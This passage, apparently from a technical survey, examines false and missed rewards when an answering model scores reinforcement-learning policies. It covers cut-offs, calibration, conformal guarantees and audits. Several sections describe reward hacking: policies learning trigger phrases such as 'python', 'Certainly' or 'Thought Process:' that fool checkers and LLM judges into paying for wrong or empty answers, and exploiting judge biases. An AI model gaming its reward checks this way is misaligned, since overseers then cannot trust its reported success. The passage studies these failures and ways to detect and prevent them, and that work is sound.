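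| False rewards found | Upper limit on the rate after 100 cases | Cases needed for an upper limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 473 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 628 |

A 3% limit on the false reward rate can be too high early in training, when most attempts lack support. Suppose that 20 attempts in 1,000 have support and the program rewards 18 of them. A false reward rate of 3% on the other 980 adds about 29 false rewards, so more than 60% of the rewards go to guesses. To be confident that at least 90% of rewards go to supported attempts at this stage, the designer would need to limit the false reward rate to about 0.2%, which requires about 1,500 clean cases.

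Carta and colleagues also checked only the start of each trajectory, whereas EAGER queries its answerer at every step. If each query had an independent 1% chance of rewarding a guess, 40 queries would produce at least one false reward in about a third of episodes. The answerer also needed repeated attempts to get the first masked words, which is another reason to check later steps. A better test runs whole episodes in which the agent never performs the action that the question is about, and counts an episode as one error if the program gives a reward at any step. The sample size should be the number of episodes, because four questions about the same episode are not independent cases.

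### Setting a cut-off from the costs of the two errors

Suppose the evidence supports the answer with probability *p*, a false reward costs *F* and a missed reward costs *M*. Paying has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because it is a mistake only when support is missing. Withholding has an expected cost of *pM*. Paying is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

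If a false reward is four times as harmful as a missed one, the program should give the reward only when *p* exceeds 4/5, or 0.8. The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally harmful, and 0.9 if a false reward is nine times as harmful.

This is a version of a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a form in which a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a fixed loss *c*, so the classifier should answer when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the cut-off is again 0.8.

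For a question-answering reward, *p* must be the probability of support, not the probability that the answer is right. With a trained null option, the probability of support is roughly 1 minus the probability of "no answer". If one answer holds nearly all the remaining probability, a cut-off of 0.8 requires that answer to be four times as probable as "no answer", so τ is ln 4, or about 1.4.

*VLAW* (2026) uses the same number in practice. It trains robot policies with a reward model that classifies each attempt as a success or failure from 16 frames. Direct yes-or-no replies gave too many false successes, and accepting an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8 substantially reduced them. If that probability were accurate, this threshold would weight a false reward four times as heavily as a missed one.

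The harm from a false or missed reward depends on how the program uses the reward. A caption gets one score, so a missed reward is lost for good. In EAGER, an abstention only delays the bonus, while a false reward uses it up. Early in an episode, this makes *F* large and *M* small, which justifies a high cut-off.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which abstaining is final. Their language model stops partway through an answer when its expected chance of success falls below a fixed reward for abstaining. They prove that this rule earns at least as much as never abstaining if the model knows that chance exactly. But a rule that waits until a later point can sometimes do better, because an attempt that looks unpromising may recover. An answerer that only withholds a bonus until the next step can still benefit from such a recovery.

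### Calibration and coverage

The cost rule needs probabilities that match observed frequencies. An answerer is *calibrated* for support if, for example, the evidence supports its answer in 80% of the cases where it assigns support a probability of 0.8. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and that in practice they never are.

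The rule depends only on which side of the cut-off a case falls. With a cut-off of 0.8, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A designer can sort the labelled cases by the answerer's score, group neighbouring scores and find the share of cases with support in each group. If support reaches 80% only at a score of 0.93, the score cut-off should be 0.93. This works as long as higher scores go with more support, and the groups near the cut-off need the most cases.

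A *precision–coverage curve* shows the precision at each level of *coverage*, the share of cases in which the answerer gives an answer. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage and usually lowers precision. When the curve is used to set a reward, unsupported answers should count as errors even if they are right. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, summarise such a curve by the largest share of questions that a model can answer while at most 5% of its answers are wrong. They compared two ways of training a language model to state its confidence. Both models got 73.1% of a set of mathematics questions right, but at the 5% limit the model trained with the weaker method could answer only 0.8% of the questions, while the other could answer 42.4%. The weaker method rewards a confidence of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, which gives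 the model little reason to distinguish more certain answers from less certain ones.

If a classifier accepts only answers with at least a 0.8 chance of being right, its average precision is above 80%, because most accepted answers have higher probabilities than the cut-off. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that, under the optimal rule, the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. With a cut-off of 0.8, each additional answer accepted at the margin therefore adds about 0.2 errors. If a designer lowers the cut-off until average precision is only 80%, the program will reward some answers whose probability of support is below 0.8, which the cost rule would reject.

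### What statistical guarantees promise

Several methods choose a cut-off from labelled *calibration data* and attach a guarantee to it. They belong to *selective prediction*, the study of models that may decline to answer, and many draw on *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on past cases to set limits on future errors. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these guarantees cover different things. Standard conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and limits how often the set omits the right one, but it does not directly limit how often a single accepted answer is wrong.

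*Pause and Reflect* (2026) limits confident errors as a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. Even when this share is low, a large share of the rewards can be false. If 1,000 attempts produce 12 earned rewards and 10 false ones, the false ones occur on only 1% of attempts but make up 45% of rewards. A model that always abstains also satisfies the guarantee, according to the paper.

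Limits on errors among accepted answers are closer to what a reward needs. *SCOPE* (2026), which concerns language models that compare pairs of responses, limits the expected share of wrong judgments among accepted ones. Badshah and colleagues go further by requiring 95% confidence that the chosen cut-off keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a set level. An expected rate can meet its target even when some calibration sets produce bad cut-offs, as long as others offset them.

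A strict error limit can leave few answers. When Qwen3-14B judged a smaller model's answers to factual questions from Natural Questions, it gave a verdict on 81% of them with the limit at 20%, but on only 5% with the limit at 10%. Badshah and colleagues also let an uncertain judge search the web before deciding whether to abstain, which raised another judge's coverage on the same questions from 7% to 82% with the limit at 20%. A question-answering reward can't safely copy this step, because the search might supply the answer that the policy's evidence lacks. The program could instead pass doubtful cases to a larger answerer that reads the same evidence.

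Trying many cut-offs weakens the guarantee, since one of them may look good by chance. Badshah and colleagues offer a correction that divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of cut-offs tried. With 20 cut-offs, showing a false reward rate below 1% would take about 600 clean cases instead of 300. Alternatively, a designer can choose the cut-off on one half of the labelled cases and measure its errors on the other half.

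The most serious limitation is that the calibration cases must resemble the later ones. Badshah and colleagues assume that both sets of cases are drawn independently from the same source. Conformal methods often need only *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistical pattern. Training breaks both assumptions because it is meant to change the policy's output. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data but claims no conformal guarantee when the data shift.

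A mild shift may do no harm. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months, many of the top results had changed, but errors stayed within the limits. However, the judge's verdicts did not drive those changes, whereas training changes a policy in whatever way raises its reward.

### Comparing a loose rule with a strict one

Suppose, with invented figures, that a loose rule pays 90% of earned rewards and has a false reward rate of 16.7%, which is what blind guessing among six colours would give. A strict rule pays 60% of earned rewards and has a false reward rate of 1%. *OS-Themis* (2026), a work on rewards for agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that precision depends on how often the policy succeeds:

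precision = *s* × *a* / [*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *f*]

where *s* is the share of attempts with real support, *a* the share of earned rewards that the program pays and *f* the false reward rate. The table gives payments per 1,000 attempts. Its last column shows how many missed rewards one false reward must be worth before the strict rule has the lower total cost.

| Attempts with support | Loose rule: earned / false | Precision | Strict rule: earned / false | Precision | Break-even cost of a false reward |
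|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 / 163 | 10% | 12 / 10 | 55% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 90 / 150 | 38% | 60 / 9 | 87% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 450 / 83 | 84% | 300 / 5 | 98% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 720 / 33 | 96% | 480 / 2 | 99.6% | 7.7 |

The strict rule helps most early in training. At a success rate of 2%, it removes 153 false rewards and loses 6 earned ones, so it is better even if a false reward does only a twentieth as much harm as a missed one. At 80%, it removes 31 false rewards and loses 240 earned ones. If a false reward does four times as much harm as a missed one, the loose rule becomes better once about two thirds of attempts have support.

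According to Gupta and Joshi, some researchers advise putting precision first, while others advise maximising *J*, which is 1 minus the false reward rate minus the missed reward rate. The loose rule has a *J* of 0.73 and the strict one 0.59, so maximising *J* means choosing the loose rule at every success rate in the table. The disagreement is about how much a false reward matters compared with a missed one. Maximising *J* gives the two rates equal weight. At a success rate of 2%, there are 49 unsupported attempts for each supported one, so a false reward counts one forty-ninth as much as a missed reward. *J* is relevant to the speed of learning when errors are random, but it is a poor measure of how many rewards were earned.

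Missed rewards also do the most harm early in training, when the learner has few successes to learn from. Per 1,000 attempts, the strict rule rewards 12 of these successes and the loose rule rewards 18. One remedy is to make 50% more attempts, which takes more computation. With 1,500 attempts, the strict rule also rewards 18 successes, and it gives about 15 false rewards instead of the loose rule's 163.

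Extra attempts help only if the missed rewards are scattered. If the answerer always abstains on one kind of success, such as a long route through several rooms, the policy won't learn that route however many attempts it makes. This is another reason to measure missed rewards separately for hard tasks.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows the dangers of both missed and false rewards in training runs for a robot policy. One reward model wrongly approved only 10% to 20% of failures, and about 80% of the attempts it approved were real successes (its precision). But it missed many successes, and after 200 training steps the policy still succeeded about half the time, as it had at the start. A model with similar precision that missed fewer successes produced steady improvement over 200 steps. In a 500-step run with such a model, the success rate rose and then collapsed as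 precision fell sharply. These are individual runs, so they don't show how many missed rewards are too many. They fit the advice in *OS-Themis* to give up some earned rewards for a larger cut in false ones only while enough successes are still rewarded.

### Changing the threshold during training

The cost rule itself calls for a changing cut-off. Suppose the answerer's probabilities are accurate on a test set in which half the cases have support. If only 2% of the policy's attempts have support, a score of 0.8 overstates the case for paying. On the test set, it means odds of 4 to 1. During training, the odds are 4 × (2/98), or about 0.08 to 1, so the true probability of support is below 8%. The program has to demand a higher score to reach a true probability of 0.8:

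| Attempts with support | Score needed | Margin τ over "no answer" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.995 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 0.973 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0 |

These figures assume that a false reward is always four times as bad as a missed one. If missed rewards were ten times as bad at the start as they are later, the first score would fall to about 0.95, which is still higher than the score needed at a success rate of 50%. The figures also assume that only the proportion of supported attempts changes, and that each kind of attempt still looks the same to the answerer.

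That second assumption often fails. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models check mathematics solutions written by weaker and stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, whose mistakes were more consistent with the rest of the solution. If a policy's unsupported work becomes more convincing in the same way, relaxing the threshold on schedule would be a mistake.

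False rewards can also become more common because the policy learns what triggers them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a deliberately flawed checker accepted wrong answers of certain lengths. Its false reward rate stayed below 0.3 in most settings but rose to about 0.5 in some, typically when the range of accepted lengths was wide and so easier for answers to fall within.

The designer should therefore measure again, on a fresh sample of the policy's work, before relaxing the threshold. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, but a threshold that changes also needs measurements in between. If the false reward rate on half-finished work has risen, the threshold should stay the same or go up, even though the policy now succeeds more often.

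Rodriguez and Rohrbach recompute their thresholds throughout training from the model's recent answers. They found that using recent answers mattered more than using many, because the model had changed since it produced the older ones. In their method, it is already known which answers are correct, but a designer who needs labels for support may have to pay people to produce them. Sampling answers at a few planned points is then cheaper than sampling throughout training.

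Changing the threshold changes the reward. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abrupt or unmonitored changes can encourage the policy to exploit loopholes. They can also disrupt training methods that use a second network to predict future rewards, because the network's targets shift. Changing the threshold in small steps reduces these risks. Attempts that are compared with each other should all face the same threshold, or one may gain credit just for being scored under a looser one. To see whether a change helped, the designer should track task success, as judged by the simulator or by people, because a looser threshold raises the average reward even if the policy hasn't improved.

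## What false and missed rewards do during training

The loose rule compared earlier has a false reward rate of 16.7% and a missed reward rate of 10%, while the strict rule's rates are 1% and 40%. The strict rule's rewards are more precise, but the loose rule has the higher *J*, at 0.73 against 0.59. Which measure matters depends on whether the policy can cause the false rewards. If it can't, *J* is a fair guide to how fast the policy learns. If it can, training makes false rewards more common, so error rates measured before training are a poor guide to the result.

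### Random errors and the learning signal

An error is *random* if its chance depends only on whether the attempt has support, and on nothing else about the attempt. With a false reward rate *f* and a missed reward rate *m*, an unsupported attempt then earns *f* on average and a supported one earns 1 − *m*. Both cases fit one formula:

expected reward = *f* + *J* × (1 if supported, 0 if not), with *J* = 1 − *f* − *m*

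The first term is the same for every attempt, so it disappears when training subtracts the group's average. Supported attempts therefore receive *J* more credit on average than unsupported ones. If *J* is 0, as with an answerer that triggers a reward for half of all attempts regardless of their content, the reward doesn't distinguish supported attempts from unsupported ones. If *J* is negative, unsupported attempts receive more credit on average.

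Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this on a three-billion-parameter language model learning to write Python programs. They judged each program with unit tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. The table gives its average over five runs after two passes through about 10,000 training problems.

| False reward rate | Missed reward rate | *J* | Problems solved |
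|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Models made less progress as *J* fell, almost none when it was zero, and got worse when it was negative. The error rates in the second row are nearly the same as the loose rule's, and the model trained with those rates still made about three quarters of the progress possible with clean rewards.

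The mathematical analysis in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that when *J* is positive, random errors only delay learning. A *J* of 0.5 would roughly double the training needed to reach the same accuracy, but the runs were too short to confirm this. The prediction also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many training methods include one, and the policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. With a lower *J*, it settles at a lower accuracy, however long training lasts.

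At a *J* of 0.3, false rewards did more harm than missed ones. The model gained 1.8 points with only false rewards and 3.2 with only missed ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to how quickly the last mistakes disappear late in training. But that part of their analysis predicts faster progress without missed rewards, and the run without them did worse.

A better explanation may be that their training method divides each credit by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. For very large groups, the gap between supported and unsupported attempts then becomes

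*J* / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

where *q* is the share of attempts that the program pays. A rule that rarely pays gives each payment more weight. For the loose and strict rules, the gaps work out as follows:

| Attempts with support | Very large groups: loose / strict | Groups of eight: loose / strict |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9 / 4.0 | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.7 / 2.3 | 1.5 / 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 / 1.3 | 1.4 / 1.2 |
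| 80% | 1.7 / 1.2 | 1.5 / 1.1 |

In very large groups, the strict rule gives the stronger signal until about 30% of attempts have support, but it never does in groups of eight, the size Rad and colleagues used. At a success rate of 2%, the strict rule gives no reward in about 84% of such groups, so the policy learns nothing from them. If all errors were random, the loose rule would therefore be better for small groups, even early in training, when most of its rewards are false.

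*J* also does not always predict how training will go. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes *J* 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. *Spurious Rewards*, which their survey also covers, found that completely random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, while other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why the Qwen model improved, and some suspect it had already seen the test questions.

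### Why some guesses cancel and others grow

When a guess earns every attempt in a group the same reward, the rewards cancel out, so the question is wasted but the policy learns nothing false. Lucky guesses don't cancel within a group, but they average out over many groups because the captions that get lucky are worded differently each time, so no habit is steadily reinforced.

Now suppose two captions in a group of eight win because both say "every detail is clearly visible", a phrase that makes the answerer choose an option when it should abstain. The credits in this group are the same as if the two had won by luck. But captions with the phrase will also win more often in later groups, so the policy learns to write it. This is an *exploitable error*, a false reward that the policy can learn to trigger.

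A policy can exploit elimination in the same way. A BabyAI agent sees only part of its surroundings, so if it turns towards the box in only some attempts in the one-box room, the answerer can supply "red" for those attempts alone. The reward then depends on whether the agent looks at the box, and the policy learns to look at the box because that is easier than lifting it.

A small error rate can grow quickly once the policy can influence it. Suppose a phrase always earns a false reward, and each update raises the odds of the policy using it by 5%. If the phrase starts in 1% of attempts, it appears in more than half after 95 updates and in about 94% after 150. If it starts in a sixth of attempts, it passes half after 33 updates. On these assumptions, the strict rule's lower false reward rate delays that point by about 60 updates, which may or may not be long enough for honest work to become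 the better-rewarded habit.

When every attempt contains the phrase, the program rewards every attempt, so the false reward rate is 100%, the missed reward rate is 0, and *J* is 0, whatever it was before training. A favourable *J* before training is therefore not enough to choose between the two rules. The loose rule is safe only if the policy can't learn to trigger its extra false rewards.

If the answerer is deterministic, it is harder to judge whether the policy can exploit its errors, because any text that causes an error could cause it again. The policy can exploit these errors if the texts that cause them share a feature it can learn. A designer can check for such features by grouping texts by wording, length or behaviour and comparing how often each group earns false rewards. If captions with a certain phrase earn false rewards 30% of the time and other captions 1% of the time, the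 average rate hides an exploitable error.

### Experiments with exploitable errors

The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true answer. The researchers then added specific flaws to the checker and trained a separate copy of each model with each flaw. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which got 20.6% of sums right before training, finished with these scores:

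| Flaw in the checker | Sums right after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Pays half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Withholds half of earned rewards at random | 84.1% |
| Pays any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Pays any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Pays any response that contains "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors in the reward lowered this model's score by a few points at most, while rewarding the word "python" destroyed its ability to do the task. The model wrote something resembling Python code, rather than just adding the word to its usual working, and then made up the number that the code would print. When rewarded for "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly correct working. It stopped improving because nearly every response earned the reward, so the reward barely distinguished good responses from bad ones.

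The difference lies in the behaviour that accompanies the trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* measures this by the *conditional advantage*, the average credit that responses containing the trigger would earn from a perfect checker. A negative value means these responses are worse than average. In further runs with OLMo3-7B, the phrase "reason step by" initially appeared in 12.8% of responses and had a slightly negative conditional advantage. When the checker rewarded it, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but initially appeared in only 5.9% of responses. It disappeared, and accuracy reached 89%.

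What the policy tends to write before training therefore matters as much as the checker's flaw. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other model did not harm it.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a clean checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the true rewards, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works. A likelier reason is that a correct answer earned the reward every time. These models improved quickly, and once they were right more than half the time, using the trigger instead of trying to solve the problem earned less reward than trying to solve it.

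A policy that rarely succeeds doesn't have this protection. A trigger that replaces real work is profitable whenever its false reward rate exceeds what other attempts earn on average:

*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

where *s* is the share of attempts with support. Under the strict rule, this average is about 2% when *s* is 2%, so nearly any trigger is worth learning. When *s* is 80%, it is still only 48%, compared with 75% under the loose rule. Missed rewards thus make exploitation more attractive by reducing the pay for honest work. A strict threshold has to block triggers well enough to make up for this.

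A checker's natural flaws can have the same effect as planted ones. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer general questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging each response against a reference answer. Training collapsed, and on 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the model's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were similar openers with no answer after them. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

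Missed rewards can also change what a policy learns, though usually with less damage. In one run from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and still learned the sums. OLMo learned to use repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A policy can work around missed rewards like these if some form of good work still earns a reward, but if the checker rejects everything in one subject, the policy can't learn that subject from the reward.

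### How far these results apply to answerers

All of these experiments concern programs that check answers or models that judge them. None used an answerer that reads evidence and may abstain, so applying the results to question-answering rewards is an inference.

An answerer should be harder to exploit than a judge in one respect. A single phrase can get a judge to say yes on every question, but an answerer has to supply the expected answer, and no fixed phrase contains the right answer to every question. If a phrase only stops the answerer from abstaining when it has four equally likely options, the false reward rate can't exceed 25%. That is still far higher than the reward rate for honest attempts when only 2% of them succeed.

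Other ways of triggering false rewards could work better. A caption can mention things that are common in similar scenes, whether or not they are present, so the answerer often finds a plausible option. An agent that writes its own notes could copy the answer from its instruction ("I have picked up the red box") without doing anything. No abstention threshold will stop either of these, so the program has to keep the agent's claims out of the evidence or check them against the environment.

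The closest direct evidence comes from Dr. Free, described earlier, in which a question writer apparently adapted to a fixed scoring model within two rounds of training. The scoring model rated questions rather than a policy's evidence, but like an answerer, it measured confidence in an answer.

### Drift and overconfidence

A fixed answerer can become less reliable during training even if the policy exploits nothing, because a better policy's mistakes can be more convincing. Selection adds to the problem when the answerer's confidence is sometimes too low and sometimes too high. The program rewards unsupported attempts only when the confidence passes the threshold, so training reinforces the kinds of evidence on which the answerer is most overconfident. Raising the threshold leaves fewer such cases, but those that remain are the answerer's most confident mistakes, and raising it further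 may not remove them.

Gupta and Joshi report a study of judges with eight planted biases, in which policies exploited six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps but never the other two. In another study, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria, and the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

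A designer can search for overconfident cases before the policy finds them. Zhao and colleagues took three phrases known to fool judges and searched about 1.5 million entries for similar sentences. One they found, "Let's do this step by step", made GPT-4o wrongly approve answers to half the problems in a school mathematics set. The equivalent test for an answerer would add candidate phrases to evidence that lacks the answer and count how often the answerer stops abstaining.

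The cases this search finds can be used as training examples. Zhao and colleagues had a language model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture rejected nearly all of ten test phrases that weren't in its training data, and it agreed with people about as well as before. For an answerer, the equivalent examples are the cut-off records suggested earlier as "no answer" examples.

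Zhao and colleagues tested their improved judge only on fixed responses. *AdvJudge-Zero*, which Gupta and Joshi also survey, tested a similar improvement during training, and the improvement prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time, so the search needs repeating after each improvement.

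### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a program can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their *backward correction* replaces each reward *r* with

(*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

Under the strict rule, a granted reward becomes 0.99/0.59, or about 1.68, and a withheld reward becomes −0.017. A supported attempt then earns 0.6 × 1.68 − 0.4 × 0.017 = 1 on average, and an unsupported one earns 0, as with a perfect answerer. The formula also makes rewards noisier, and if *J* were 0.1, it would multiply the difference between a rewarded and an unrewarded attempt by ten.

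The correction must come after the step that compares attempts in a group. The correction subtracts one constant from the reward and divides by another. If a method then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, it cancels the correction, and the update would be the same as with uncorrected rewards. Cai and colleagues avoid this by passing the corrected values directly to the update.

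The *forward correction* needs only the missed reward rate, *m*. It gives each rewarded attempt a weight of *m* and each unrewarded one a weight of *m* − 1. Under the strict rule, these weights are 0.4 and −0.6. On average, supported attempts get a weight of 0 and unsupported ones get −*J*. Making unsupported attempts less probable raises the probability of supported ones, so the policy still moves in the right direction.

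To estimate *m* during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a second model. If that model checks 10% of the rejected answers and overturns five rejections, they estimate that 50 rewards were missed. They compare this with the number of rewards given, assuming that all of those were correct.

That assumption works for a checker that rarely approves wrong answers, but it fails when the answerer guesses. If 2% of 1,000 attempts have support, the loose rule correctly rewards 18 of them, misses the other 2, and falsely rewards 163 unsupported attempts. Even with a perfect second model, the estimated missed reward rate would be 2/183, or about 1%, because the denominator includes the 163 false rewards. The true rate is 2/20, or 10%.

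According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised one score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real checkers, the gains over an ordinary rule-based reward were smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points. The forward correction failed in a study where the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. None of the researchers covered in their survey had tested either correction against false rewards that a model could exploit.

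There is little reason to expect either correction to help, because both use an average error rate and a trigger's error rate is much higher. Under the strict rule, the backward correction would count each triggered reward as 1.68, as if it were probably earned.

Occasional correct rewards may help more. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. One of these clean steps in every ten was enough for models trained with the milder flaws to keep improving. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing collapse took a clean step every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. For an agent in a simulator, the program can easily supply clean steps by checking whether the box has left the floor. For captions, clean steps would require people or a more reliable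 model that can see the picture.

### What to monitor

The *abstention rate* on the policy's new attempts is the easiest figure to track. It should fall as the policy gets better at producing evidence, but it also falls when the policy learns to make the answerer overconfident. A designer can tell these causes apart by measuring the rate only on attempts known to lack support, where it should stay high. The rate on the original test set would stay the same in either case, because neither the answerer nor the test cases have changed.

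*Reward given before any progress* is a more direct sign of guessing. In a simulator, the program can record every bonus given before the agent has touched the object named in the question. For captions, it can score the first few words alone and compare that score with the whole caption's. If the first few words score nearly as high, the answerer is probably relying on hints, or on a phrase that the policy has learned to put first. Other early signs of the collapse reported by Zhao and colleagues were that responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moved rapidly away from its starting model. Response length isn't a reliable warning by itself, because some collapsing runs in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* produced very long responses.

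The most informative measure is the *gap between reward and audited success*. A person or the simulator checks a random sample of attempts for real support, and the designer compares the result with the share that the program paid. The two shares needn't be equal even when all is well. If 30% of attempts have support, the strict rule should pay

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 18.7%

of them. If it actually pays 35%, and the missed reward rate hasn't changed, the false reward rate has risen from 1% to (0.35 − 0.18)/0.70, or about 24%. A rising reward with flat audited success is the pattern to look for.

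An audit of 100 attempts measures a success rate of 30% to within about 9 percentage points, and an audit of 400 measures it to within about 4.5. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the false reward rate approached 100% within about 50 steps when the checker accepted approximate answers, so audits several hundred steps apart could miss the whole change. Small, frequent audits early in training are more useful than a large one at the end. The designer should also save copies of the policy between audits, because a policy that has collapsed onto a trigger may no longer produce enough good attempts for a repaired answerer to reward.

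## When the model being trained is also the answerer

So far, the policy has produced evidence for a separate answerer to read. In many training runs, the policy instead answers the question itself, from memory or from documents it has retrieved, and the program compares its reply with a stored answer. The designer then has no separate answerer to make more cautious, so the policy has to learn when to abstain. It will learn this only if abstaining sometimes gets a higher reward than guessing.

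With a right-or-wrong reward, abstaining is never the model's better choice, because even a poor guess scores higher on average than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common training objectives therefore favour guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) show the effect in *TruthRL*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions from the CRAG benchmark without giving it any documents. Before training, it got 40.1% right and 44.5% wrong, and abstained on the other 15.4%. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, it never abstained, and got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong, an increase of 2.7 points in right answers and 12.7 points in wrong ones.

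### The threshold set by the payoffs

The usual remedy is a *ternary reward*, which has three values: +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong answer. If the policy has a chance *p* of being right, answering is worth

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*

on average. This is more than abstaining earns when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

| Penalty *L* | Threshold | Average reward for an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
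|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.00 |

This is the earlier penalty rule, with a penalty of *L* for giving a wrong answer and 1 for withholding a right one. But *p*, which was the chance that anything supports the answer, is now the chance that the answer is right.

Designers can also move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining, as with CaptionQA's scoring rule. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, *a* for abstaining and *w* for a wrong answer, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right, *p*, exceeds (*a* − *w*)/(1 − *w*). Setting *a* to 1 makes the threshold 1, so the policy should abstain unless it is certain. Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019) observed this in *Learning When Not to Answer*, where a system that received the same reward for "no answer" as for a right answer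 learned to give only "no answer".

Their own ternary reward is an early form of the method. Their agent answers questions by following links in a network of facts, and they added a "no answer" link to every item. A right answer scored 10, "no answer" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −0.1. Of the questions the agent answered, the share it got right rose from 24.75% to 40.11%. It declined about 42% of questions, but the share of all questions it got right fell by only 1.3 percentage points.

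The formula gives a threshold of only 0.1/10.1, or about 1%, for those payoffs, so that much abstention is surprising. When Godin and colleagues cut the reward for a right answer to 0.625, the threshold rose to only 14%, yet the agent almost never answered. The formula applies to a policy that can already estimate its chance of being right. Early in training, the agent's chances are much worse than they will be later, so it may learn to abstain before it learns to answer.

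### What a fixed penalty achieves

TruthRL uses *L* = 1. Wei and colleagues explain the benefit of its ternary reward with a group of two attempts at the same question, one wrong and one abstaining. A right-or-wrong reward scores both the same, so neither gains credit. The ternary reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1, so the update favours abstaining. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer gets the most credit.

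They also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows the results on CRAG when Llama-3.1-8B could read retrieved documents. The first row uses the right-or-wrong reward, which treats abstentions as errors.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
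| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

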